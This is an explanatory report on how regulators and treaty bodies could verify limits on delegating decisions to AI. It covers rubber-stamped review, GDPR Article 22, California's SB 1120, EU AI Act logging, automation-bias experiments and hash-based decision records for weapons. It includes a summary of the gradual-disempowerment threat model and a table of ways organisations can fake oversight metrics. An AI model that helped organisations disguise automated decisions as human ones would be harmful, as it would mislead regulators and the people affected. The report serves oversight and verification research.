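# Checking limits on AI decision-making through audits, records and insider reports

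## What a limit on AI delegation is, and why technical checks alone do not confirm it

An organisation delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system make the decision instead of using it to inform a person who does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) counts authority, responsibility and accountability among the things that pass along with a task. A delegation limit is a rule that forbids such delegation for a given kind of decision and requires a person to make the decision or actually review it. Some governments already have such rules, and researchers have proposed more. Finding out from the outside whether an organisation obeys one of these rules is much harder than writing it.

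When a health insurer receives a claim for an operation, an AI model may compare it with the policy and the patient's history and recommend refusal. If a claims doctor reads the file and could decide otherwise, the doctor makes the decision with the model's help, but if the refusal letter is sent automatically, the insurer has delegated the decision to the model. The same distinction applies if a welfare agency uses a model to score applications for a disability benefit, and an official either weighs each application or lets the score stand. In a remotely operated weapon, software may mark an object in the camera image as a target, while an operator either chooses whether to strike or has a few seconds to object.

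Most of the trouble comes from rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves an AI's output without exercising judgment on it. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right on paper to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval isn't worth much unless reviewers have adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A doctor reviewing insurance claims, for example, may see only a summary that the model wrote, and a weapon's operator may understand the situation but have no time to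 think about it.

Canada's federal institutions already work under a delegation limit. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by their impact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that at the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, and humans must also be involved at specific points during the process. Since 2023, institutions have also had to publish an impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before they launch a system. Those documents describe the system as its owners planned it, but they don't show who decided a particular case.

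### Why people propose limits

One motive for limiting AI delegation is accountability. A doctor knows beforehand that wrongly refusing treatment may lead to a complaint or a court case. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when an AI system makes the same choice, the response happens around the system, and accountability moves away from the process that selected the action.

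Another reason to limit delegation is that a fault in a model can recur in every file of the same type, whereas a tired official gets one file wrong. Someone who reads the files carefully has a chance of noticing the fault. This argument weakens as models improve. Where a model already makes fewer errors than officials do, putting a person in charge may reduce accuracy.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about a slower risk. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that influence, even if no AI system malfunctions or seizes power. Competition drives the process because firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms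 that cede control to AI, and states feel the same pressure from their rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios like this one and to the uninterrupted technical progress they assume.

Kulveit and colleagues' proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. They call such rules mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and companies may delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". If they are right, better AI makes it more profitable to break a limit secretly, and a limit that nobody can check will not last long.

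Organisations can be tempted to rush human review because doing so saves so much staff time. Suppose the insurer or the welfare agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year under a rule that a named person must decide each one, and an AI system drafts them all. At ten minutes per decision, human review takes about 167,000 hours a year, or 83 full-time staff working 2,000 hours each. At six seconds per decision, one employee can click through the whole caseload in about 1,670 hours, which is less than a year's work.

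The inspected organisation is the company, agency or armed force whose compliance is in question. The verifier is whoever checks that compliance, whether a regulator, an outside auditor, a treaty body or another state. In this example, the verifier must find out which of the two offices it is dealing with.

### What technical verification can establish

Most research on checking AI rules starts with hardware. Technical verification means checking compliance through chips, data centres, software or cryptographic evidence of what a computer did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that computing power suits this purpose because large training runs (the computations that create a model) need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and anyone can count operations.

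*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model under evaluation is the authentic one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the task more generally. A verifier must establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing match the owner's description and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper proposes six layers of verification, which would draw evidence from security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Three of the layers would also use evidence from people.

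*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a timestamp and a hash of all traffic in and out of a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. The owner would later have to show that its declared workloads match the hashed traffic. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured only the electric current feeding one AI chip and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among its declared work.

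Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed for checking treaty compliance are the least mature. Even if all 20 worked perfectly, checking limits on delegation would still be a problem.

### The same computation, with and without a person deciding

A verifier with the best technical evidence imaginable would hold, for each of the million decisions, what *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls an inference transcript. This is the complete record of one use of a model: which model ran, what went in and what came out. The verifier could then prove that an approved model on declared chips drafted a particular refusal in answer to a particular claim.

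The office with 83 reviewers and the office with one clerk use the same model and the same chips. The same million claims go in and the same million drafts come out, so the transcripts are identical. The offices differ only after the computation ends, in whether anyone opens the file, how long they spend on it and whether they feel free to disagree. Any surviving traces of these differences are in the case-handling software, the staff rosters and the memories of employees, not on the AI chips.

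Harack and colleagues similarly point out that a model's search for security holes in software is acceptable when a legitimate tester requests it and misuse when a criminal does, though the model's input and output may be identical. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to rules that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code, which excludes a rule that a named person must make a decision.

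A second difficulty is that an organisation could hand over every decision it makes to AI and still use far less computing than Baker and colleagues address. They focus on computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They acknowledge that smaller uses may escape, which they think has a good side because it limits government overreach. In the running example, if each draft takes 5,000 tokens (fragments of text) and a server handles 1,000 tokens a second, one server finishes the year's million drafts in 58 days.

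Where a rule bans AI from a task outright, a transcript of AI doing that task on monitored hardware is good evidence of a violation. A transcript also records what the AI proposed, so a verifier can compare it with what the organisation finally did. But even a perfect match could mean either that reviewers approved the proposals without scrutiny or that they reviewed them carefully and found no reason to overrule a very good model.

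### Which AI agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues give the broadest estimate of what states could check about one another's AI. They deliberately assume bad conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve fast, armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. They then rate six example agreements, both now and after five years of serious effort.

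| Example of agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
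| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The row on data centres is the encouraging one. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a small number of key sites in about a year, and that sturdier systems covering more hardware would take one to three years. They expect rules on how people use models to be harder to check than rules on how developers build them, because use is scattered over many places and kinds of equipment, and checking it exposes more private information. The "yes" in the data-centre row helps less with delegation limits than it might seem to, because only the computation becomes verifiable.

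AI-enabled weapons have the worst prospects for verification, and Harack and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic, make an exception for them. The main obstacle is secrecy. An adversary can use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures, so states are unlikely to let inspectors look closely enough. Weapons also move around, and their owner can load new software after inspectors leave. Proving that a weapon contains the approved model would require hardware that does not appear to exist yet. It would be hard to persuade an army to accept chips that enforce rules by shutting its weapons down. The remaining option is to log how a weapon is used and examine the logs later, perhaps with hashes to guard against tampering, but without new privacy-preserving methods, someone outside the army would have to read military data.

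One proposal by Harack and colleagues comes close to a delegation limit. The owner would show an inspector that a weapon's onboard AI has no access to the firing mechanism, so the command to fire must come from elsewhere. They acknowledge that a remote automated system could send that command. The weapon would receive the same signal whether an officer or a program sent it. The restriction would still have some value, because the weapon would have to stay in radio contact, which is difficult in wartime.

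These low ratings apply to technical methods. In the part on weapons, Harack and colleagues deliberately gave less weight to measures based on personnel, procedures and institutions. They also report that diplomats have shifted from technical definitions of autonomy to the organisational question of whether a weapon stays within a responsible chain of human command.

### Checking the organisation itself

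Organisational verification means checking compliance through records, inspections, interviews, samples of decisions and reports from insiders. It comes down to four methods:

- **Mandated records** oblige the organisation to keep a decision record for each case, a stored account of what the AI proposed, what the person saw and did, when, and who is accountable.
- **Inspection** sends the verifier's staff to see how cases actually move through the organisation and to re-examine a sample of them.
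- **Outside audits** put the records and internal controls before an independent examiner, who states a conclusion that others can rely on.
- **Insider reports** are disclosures of suspected violations by people who work, or have worked, for the inspected organisation or its suppliers.

All four produce evidence about people and are vulnerable to people who lie. Researchers disagree on how much this matters. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, and point to strong precedent. Harack and colleagues value such methods as a quick supplement but doubt that a high-stakes agreement could rest on them alone, because a state can staff its secret work with loyal people and keep everyone else away from the inspectors.

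How well a limit can be checked depends largely on who is checking whom. A regulator that supervises a company can have legal powers to demand documents, enter offices, fine offenders and protect employees who talk. The insurer with a million claims is an example of this kind of supervision. Under a voluntary accord, the verifier sees what the members have agreed to show, and a member that objects to the questions can leave.

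Checking is hardest when one state inspects another. The verifying state cannot compel answers, an intelligence service may be helping the inspected organisation, and every visit risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. The verifying state may instead settle for judging whether the other state's regulators do their work. Civil aviation and finance have similar arrangements. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer this approach because it lets them protect their most valuable secrets. It would, however, give verifiers less reliable information.

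## Writing a limit that an outsider can check

A verifier can test an organisation only against the words of the rule. Suppose the insurer with a million claims a year works under a rule that "a human must be in the loop". Even a thorough inspection would find that the office with one clerk who clicks every six seconds obeys it. The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that the phrase sets no standard for the person's involvement, so someone asleep at the switch counts as much as someone awake. The phrase also doesn't specify which loop it means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only supervises if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. An organisation that defines the loop itself can choose any loop that already includes a person.

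Limits on AI decision-making usually ban AI from a task, ban its use as the sole basis for a decision, require a person to review its output, or require a person to make the decision.

### Banning AI from the task

A total ban is the easiest wording to check, because one confirmed use proves a breach. Proof can come from an inference transcript, a software contract or an employee who saw the tool in use. An organisation can still keep to the letter of a ban by calling its model a rules engine, or by buying assessments from a contractor that uses AI. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a law on health insurance, addresses both tactics by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" and by including insurers that work through another company using one. Staff who paste a claim into a chatbot on their own phones are harder to detect.

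The bigger problem with a ban is that the insurer would lose the model's help on every file, including its help in catching mistakes, and so would have a strong incentive to cheat. A ban suits rare, grave decisions better than claims handling.

### Banning AI as the sole basis

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

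A refusal letter sent before anyone has opened the file is clear evidence of a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The word "solely" weakens this limit, because a single click by a clerk arguably takes the decision outside the article. EU data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines that they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

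The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with another way around the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could give her none because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

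The ruling gives a verifier reason to look at the pattern of outcomes rather than at who signed each decision. If the insurer's model proposes 300,000 refusals in a year and the insurer sends out 299,000, the model's drafts seem to determine the result, whoever signed the letters. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a breach doesn't depend on the affected person invoking it, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. But the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The judges' concern about circumvention was also specific to a three-party chain of agency, bank and customer. An insurer with an in-house model could argue that its doctors, unlike the bank, can see everything the model was given.

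US military policy has a similar gap between the recommendation and the final act. DiNapoli notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers weapon systems but not the software that finds targets for them. In 2020 the Army tested three AI systems that compile targeting data, generate coordinates and match targets with weapons. None of them counts as a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply until AI has done much of the target selection.

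Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban. The member states have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise text that keeps the ban but relaxes one exception. An automated decision could then count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article still applied.

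### Requiring review

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A verifier can find some breaches by reading documents and inspecting the software, for example if nobody has been assigned oversight or the screen offers no way to reject a score.

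These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do. The welfare agency could satisfy much of the text by appointing a well-trained official who has full power to reverse any score but never opens a file. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a verifier can count those confirmations.

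None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act had set that date for public-sector systems already on the market, so the welfare agency's existing software may have until then. The amendment also softened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, so a verifier may have fewer training records to request.

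### Requiring a human decision

SB 1120 comes closest to a full delegation limit. California's governor signed it in September 2024 and it took effect in January 2025, as Yoo and Harned explain in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Under the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine what is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

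"Reviewing and considering" are acts that a verifier can check for. If the insurer's software shows that nobody opened the patient's history before a refusal, that is strong evidence of a breach, even if a doctor signed the refusal. Written refusals to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so an inspector could call that person and ask about the case. The insurer must keep the AI tool open to inspection, and the state regulator must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys.

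The main weakness of SB 1120 is that it sets no minimum time for a decision, so a doctor who opens each patient's history for six seconds can claim to have considered it. The law sets only maximum periods, generally five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

The law is also unclear about approvals. Its prohibition mentions only denying, delaying and modifying, which suggests that software alone may approve a claim. Yet the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician. An inspector has to know which reading is right before listing the decisions to check. Specialists' summaries can also loosen the wording. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, describe a ban on refusals "based solely on" AI, which is closer to the weaker European formula, though they add that a clinician must review and decide.

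### Whether people placed over an AI actually decide

Rules that require review or a human decision depend on people using their judgment. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. Green also argued that the policies may do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms, and wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

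Green and Yiling Chen had already studied the problem experimentally in 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that participants deciding pretrial cases anchored on an algorithm's risk score, and that in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Newer experiments measure how often people follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to make the opposite mistake of discounting correct advice.

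Those rates are lower than Green's argument might suggest, but the experiment's design helped the participants. They committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a claims doctor may open a file with the refusal already drafted. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the AI failed to flag it. A doctor could easily make this error when reading a fluent summary that leaves out a key test result.

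The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that is usually right. In these studies, it was hard to give people useful help with their judgements.

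Defenders of human review can reply that many experiments test the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who have a reason to hurry, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. The cadets' lower error rate fits this pattern. Design may also help. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions.

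This is a reasonable defence of good review, but thirteen studies are not many. Experts also differ from crowd workers in knowledge, incentives and accountability, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. Even an expert doctor couldn't properly review 4,800 files a day at six seconds each. Reviewers' habits can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their previous habits.

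On balance, review seems to add judgment when reviewers know the field, have enough time and lose nothing by disagreeing. A rule that only requires "review" does not guarantee these conditions, so the drafter has to write them in.

### Turning "meaningful" review into observable conditions

Negotiators on autonomous weapons have argued for years about what makes human control "meaningful". DiNapoli compares four definitions from campaign groups, a think tank and the Red Cross. Together, these require time to deliberate, adequate information, accountability and usually the power to intervene. DiNapoli prefers a simpler test, whether a person can "understand and shape" the outcomes, but two honest inspectors could apply it to the same claims office and disagree.

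The conditions below are easier to measure, but an organisation that knows what the inspector measures can produce the right numbers without exercising the judgment they are meant to reflect.

| Condition | What an inspector can measure | How an organisation can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Time between opening a file and deciding | Leave files open, or lock the approval button for two minutes |
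| Access to the underlying file | Which documents the reviewer opened | Let a script open every page, or supply an AI summary as "the file" |
| Authority to overrule | Extra steps, sign-offs or loss of pay for disagreeing | Grant the power on paper and reprimand those who use it |
| Rate of overruling | Share of AI proposals that reviewers change | Set a quota, or have reviewers change trivial details |
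| Caseload per person | Decisions divided by reviewers' working hours | List people as reviewers who review nothing |

Caseload is probably the hardest to fake, because an inspector can calculate it without relying on the software's logs. If the insurer employs 20 claims doctors for 2,000 hours each, they have 40,000 hours for 1,000,000 decisions, or at most 2.4 minutes per decision on average. Payroll records can confirm the number of doctors.

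Average time per case is much easier to manipulate. A doctor who spends six seconds on each of 900 files and leaves another 100 open for 99 minutes each averages about ten minutes per file. A minimum for each case avoids this problem, but it only gives the doctor a chance to think. More time may not reduce automation bias in every setting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task.

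Requiring reviewers to overrule a set share of drafts could make decisions worse, even though the rate of overruling seems to measure their independence directly. Suppose that 1% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, or 10,000 a year. Perfect reviewers would overrule those 10,000. Reviewers who picked files at random to meet a 1% quota would also overrule 10,000, but on average only 100 of those drafts would be wrong, so they would leave 9,900 errors in place and spoil 9,900 correct drafts. A rate close to zero is still a good reason to investigate.

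A better test is for the verifier to put files with known mistakes in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on known-wrong cases, and a verifier could use similar cases to test them. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures automation bias in a related way, by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong AI output. The test stops working once staff can recognise the planted files, so the verifier has to make them look ordinary and replace them often.

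### A checkable limit for the insurer

A checkable limit for the insurer with a million claims might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need to time experienced doctors at work before setting the actual numbers.

1. A named doctor, licensed and competent in the relevant field, decides every claim. This applies equally to contractors, and to claims that any software has scored, ranked or drafted.
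2. The doctor opens the claim and the patient's records, and enters a provisional decision with a reason, before the software shows the AI's draft.
3. No doctor decides more than 48 claims in an eight-hour day. If a doctor decides a claim in under two minutes, a second doctor must decide it afresh.
4. Overruling the draft takes no more steps than accepting it. Doctors' pay and appraisals do not depend on how many claims they decide or how often they agree with the AI.
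5. The regulator may plant test files. The insurer is in breach if its doctors miss more than a tenth of the planted errors in any quarter.
6. If final decisions match the AI's drafts in more than 99% of claims in a quarter, the regulator doubles the number of test files.
7. The insurer must be able to prove that it followed points 1 to 3 for each claim and point 4 for each doctor. A claim without that proof counts as a breach.

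Like the SCHUFA ruling, point 6 uses the link between score and outcome as evidence. In point 6, however, that link is only a reason to investigate further, because careful doctors would also agree with a very good model.

Point 2 is the most expensive. It gives doctors the same protection as participants in the West Point experiment, but they must read each file without the AI's draft, so the insurer gives up much of the time it hoped to save. At 48 claims a day per doctor, it again needs about 83 full-time doctors. A manager under pressure to cut that number could let doctors see the drafts on a second screen before they enter their provisional decisions. The case-handling software would record nothing unusual, but the doctors would know.

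## Requiring records of who decided

The last point of that rule requires the insurer to prove that a doctor decided each claim. To do that, it needs a decision record for every claim, made while the doctor is working. A regulator who checks a year later cannot observe the decision, and a doctor who decides 12,000 claims a year is unlikely to remember one knee operation.

### What a decision record must hold

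Suppose the model drafts a refusal of the knee operation, but the doctor approves the operation. A record that lets the regulator reconstruct this decision might look like this.

| Field | Example | What the regulator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Case and sequence number | Claim K-20418, record 614,207 of the year | Whether the series has gaps |
| AI's proposal | Refuse; model version 4.1, instructions version 12 | Whether the doctor followed the proposal |
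| Material on screen | Surgeon's letter 10:02, scan report 10:05, AI draft 10:11 | Whether the doctor opened the file before the draft |
| Provisional decision | Approve, 10:10, "scan shows complete tear" | What the doctor thought without the AI |
| Final decision | Approve, 10:12, same reason | How long the doctor took, and whether the draft changed the result |
| Decision-maker | Doctor 37, orthopaedics, can overrule without sign-off | Whether a qualified person decided, and whom to interview |
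| Accountable manager | Head of surgical claims | Who answers for a breach |
| Other systems and firms | Contractor's software marked the claim "low priority" | Whether an earlier step had already settled the outcome |
| Seal | Hash and time, 10:12 | Whether anyone has changed the record |

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) examines more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. None combined the model's output, the business rules, the links between systems and the human part of the decision, so Solozobov designed one that does. The new format covers most of the fields above and records the time between the software's output and the person's action.

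Solozobov's format has a gap, though, when it is used to check a delegation limit. It requires a name and a reason if a person made the decision or overrode the software. If the organisation logs a decision as the model's and nobody overrode it, the record doesn't have to include a name. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to record how people review AI-written descriptions of data, likewise calls for a reason for each intervention. But people who rubber-stamp the software's output don't intervene, so the decisions that a verifier has most cause to doubt would have the least detailed records.

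The insurer's doctors should therefore give a reason for every decision, including those that match the draft. At 20 seconds each, writing a million reasons would take about 5,600 hours, or the working time of nearly three more doctors. Some doctors will paste in the same sentence every time or let the model write the reason. An inspector can at least search for repeated wording.

A verifier could instead piece a decision together afterwards from several sources. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Cobbe, Lee and Singh that does this, using evidence from each stage between commissioning a system and investigating its decisions. The paper itself says a decision should be legible from one record, made when the organisation issues the decision. In the insurer's case, a single record prevents managers from choosing later which logs to hand over. But it can't cover everything,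 because the insurer's limit also forbids paying doctors for agreeing with the AI, and the evidence on that is in contracts and appraisals.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, make it harder to produce a single record. One agent might read the scan while another checks the policy and a third writes the draft. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that in such systems no single log captures the complete decision. Solozobov's format partly addresses this problem by having each record refer to the earlier decisions that fed into it.

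Records this detailed also expose private information about patients and staff. Solozobov recommends storing personal details as hashes and replacing reviewers' names with codes. The regulator then needs the power to demand the originals and the list matching codes to names, because nobody can judge a refusal from the hash of a scan report.

### What the law requires now

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article gives a minimum list of what to record only for remote identification systems, whose matches two people must confirm. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and which people verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*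 (2026) also reads the list as applying only to these systems. The welfare agency's scoring system could therefore comply with Article 12 without logging which official decided a claim.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of effective oversight. To fill this gap, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording each transfer of authority between person and system, each point at which a person checked the work, and who was responsible for the final decision. The log would also show the system's declared role beside its observed role. For example, the insurer might call its model a drafting aid while the logs showed that more than 99% of the model's proposed refusals went out unchanged. Some voluntary standards already ask for part of this. *Agentic process evidence*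 (2026) quotes one from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that requires logs of security-critical actions to include the approver's identity.

The insurer or agency may also delete its logs before anyone asks for them. As Solozobov notes, the Act's minimum storage period is six months, so a regulator that inspects once a year might find only half the year's logs. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, authorities can demand logs from the developer, but only those the developer controls.

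Like the Act's oversight duties, the logging duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. A European standard may eventually specify what the logs should contain, and a draft was open for comment until August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Since January 2018, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) has required investment firms to report which person or computer algorithm made an investment decision. This applies when a firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. A separate field identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the order. Every algorithm needs its own permanent identification code. The purpose is to trace those responsible for market abuse.

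The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2020), has advised that a firm using another firm's algorithm must still name the person or algorithm responsible within its own organization. A later EU rule, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), requires the same kind of record from firms that trade crypto-assets.

These codes show whom the firm holds responsible, which may not be who made the decision. If a trader and an algorithm both help execute an order, the firm names the one it considers primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. A trader who accepts every suggestion from the algorithm could therefore be recorded as the decision-maker. The insurer would have the same freedom to choose whom to name if its regulator asked only for a name, so the record also needs times and a provisional decision.

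Two recent American state laws require AI companies to document their safety practices, but neither limits what anyone may delegate to AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

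Neither law requires a record of who refused a claim, but their deadlines are worth copying. If the insurer had to report within 72 hours that refusals had gone out without a doctor's decision, it would have little time to alter its files first.

### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for weapons

The most fully developed design for recording who decided comes from arms control. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed it for a treaty that would ban weapons from choosing and attacking targets by themselves but allow remotely operated ones. The scheme checks after a particular attack whether a person controlled it. It does not try to prove in advance that a weapon cannot act alone, because an owner can load new software after an inspection. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restated the design with some additions.

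1. **The state keeps a private record.** The control station saves the images and data that the operator saw, a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also saves codes for the operator and the accountable commander. These codes could be stored in physical keys that both people must guard and without which the weapon won't work.
2. **A "glass box" stores a hash and a time.** The station computes a hash of the part of the record that leads up to and includes the command to attack. The glass box keeps this hash with the time of the command. Its hardware and software are open to examination, unlike those of a black box.
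3. **The weapon keeps a matching record.** A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot or launch, notes the time and stores a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the hash and time from the control station. The command must be earlier than the shot, and the station's hash on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.
4. **Inspectors collect the hashes.** Staff of a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download their contents. Altmann adds the option of a secure remote download. A thief who stole the hashes would learn nothing about the attacks.
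5. **The state later discloses selected events.** The treaty organisation asks for the original records of some attacks, which it picks at random or because they look suspicious. Altmann suggests waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. The inspectors compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

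Altmann's two examples of suspicious events are a reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could realistically control. The swarm example works like the caseload test for the insurer.

The design partly answers the objection that an automated system could send the command to fire, because such a system would also have to produce a convincing video of an operator at the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is still difficult to prove who gave a command. An operator could lend someone the key, for instance. The scheme also covers only weapons that the state has registered and fitted with a glass box.

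Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. The boxes still need development and testing, and Altmann says researchers haven't yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. There is also no treaty to attach the scheme to. *The Science Diplomat* reported in November 2026 that governments had agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but hadn't settled whether the rules would be binding.

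### The same steps at the insurer

The insurer can follow almost the same procedure. When the doctor finishes the knee claim at 10:12, the case-handling software saves the full record. The record stays with the insurer because it contains medical details. The software computes a hash of it and immediately sends only the hash, claim number and time to a server that the regulator controls. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for a million claims fill about 32 megabytes, less than many phone videos.

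The system that prints letters and releases payments takes the place of the weapon. Before it acts on a claim, it must receive the hash of the doctor's decision, and it logs when it sends the letter or payment. If it printed a refusal at 10:09 and the doctor decided at 10:12, the doctor didn't make the decision to refuse. The regulator's staff would visit occasionally to check that nobody had built a way around the hash requirement.

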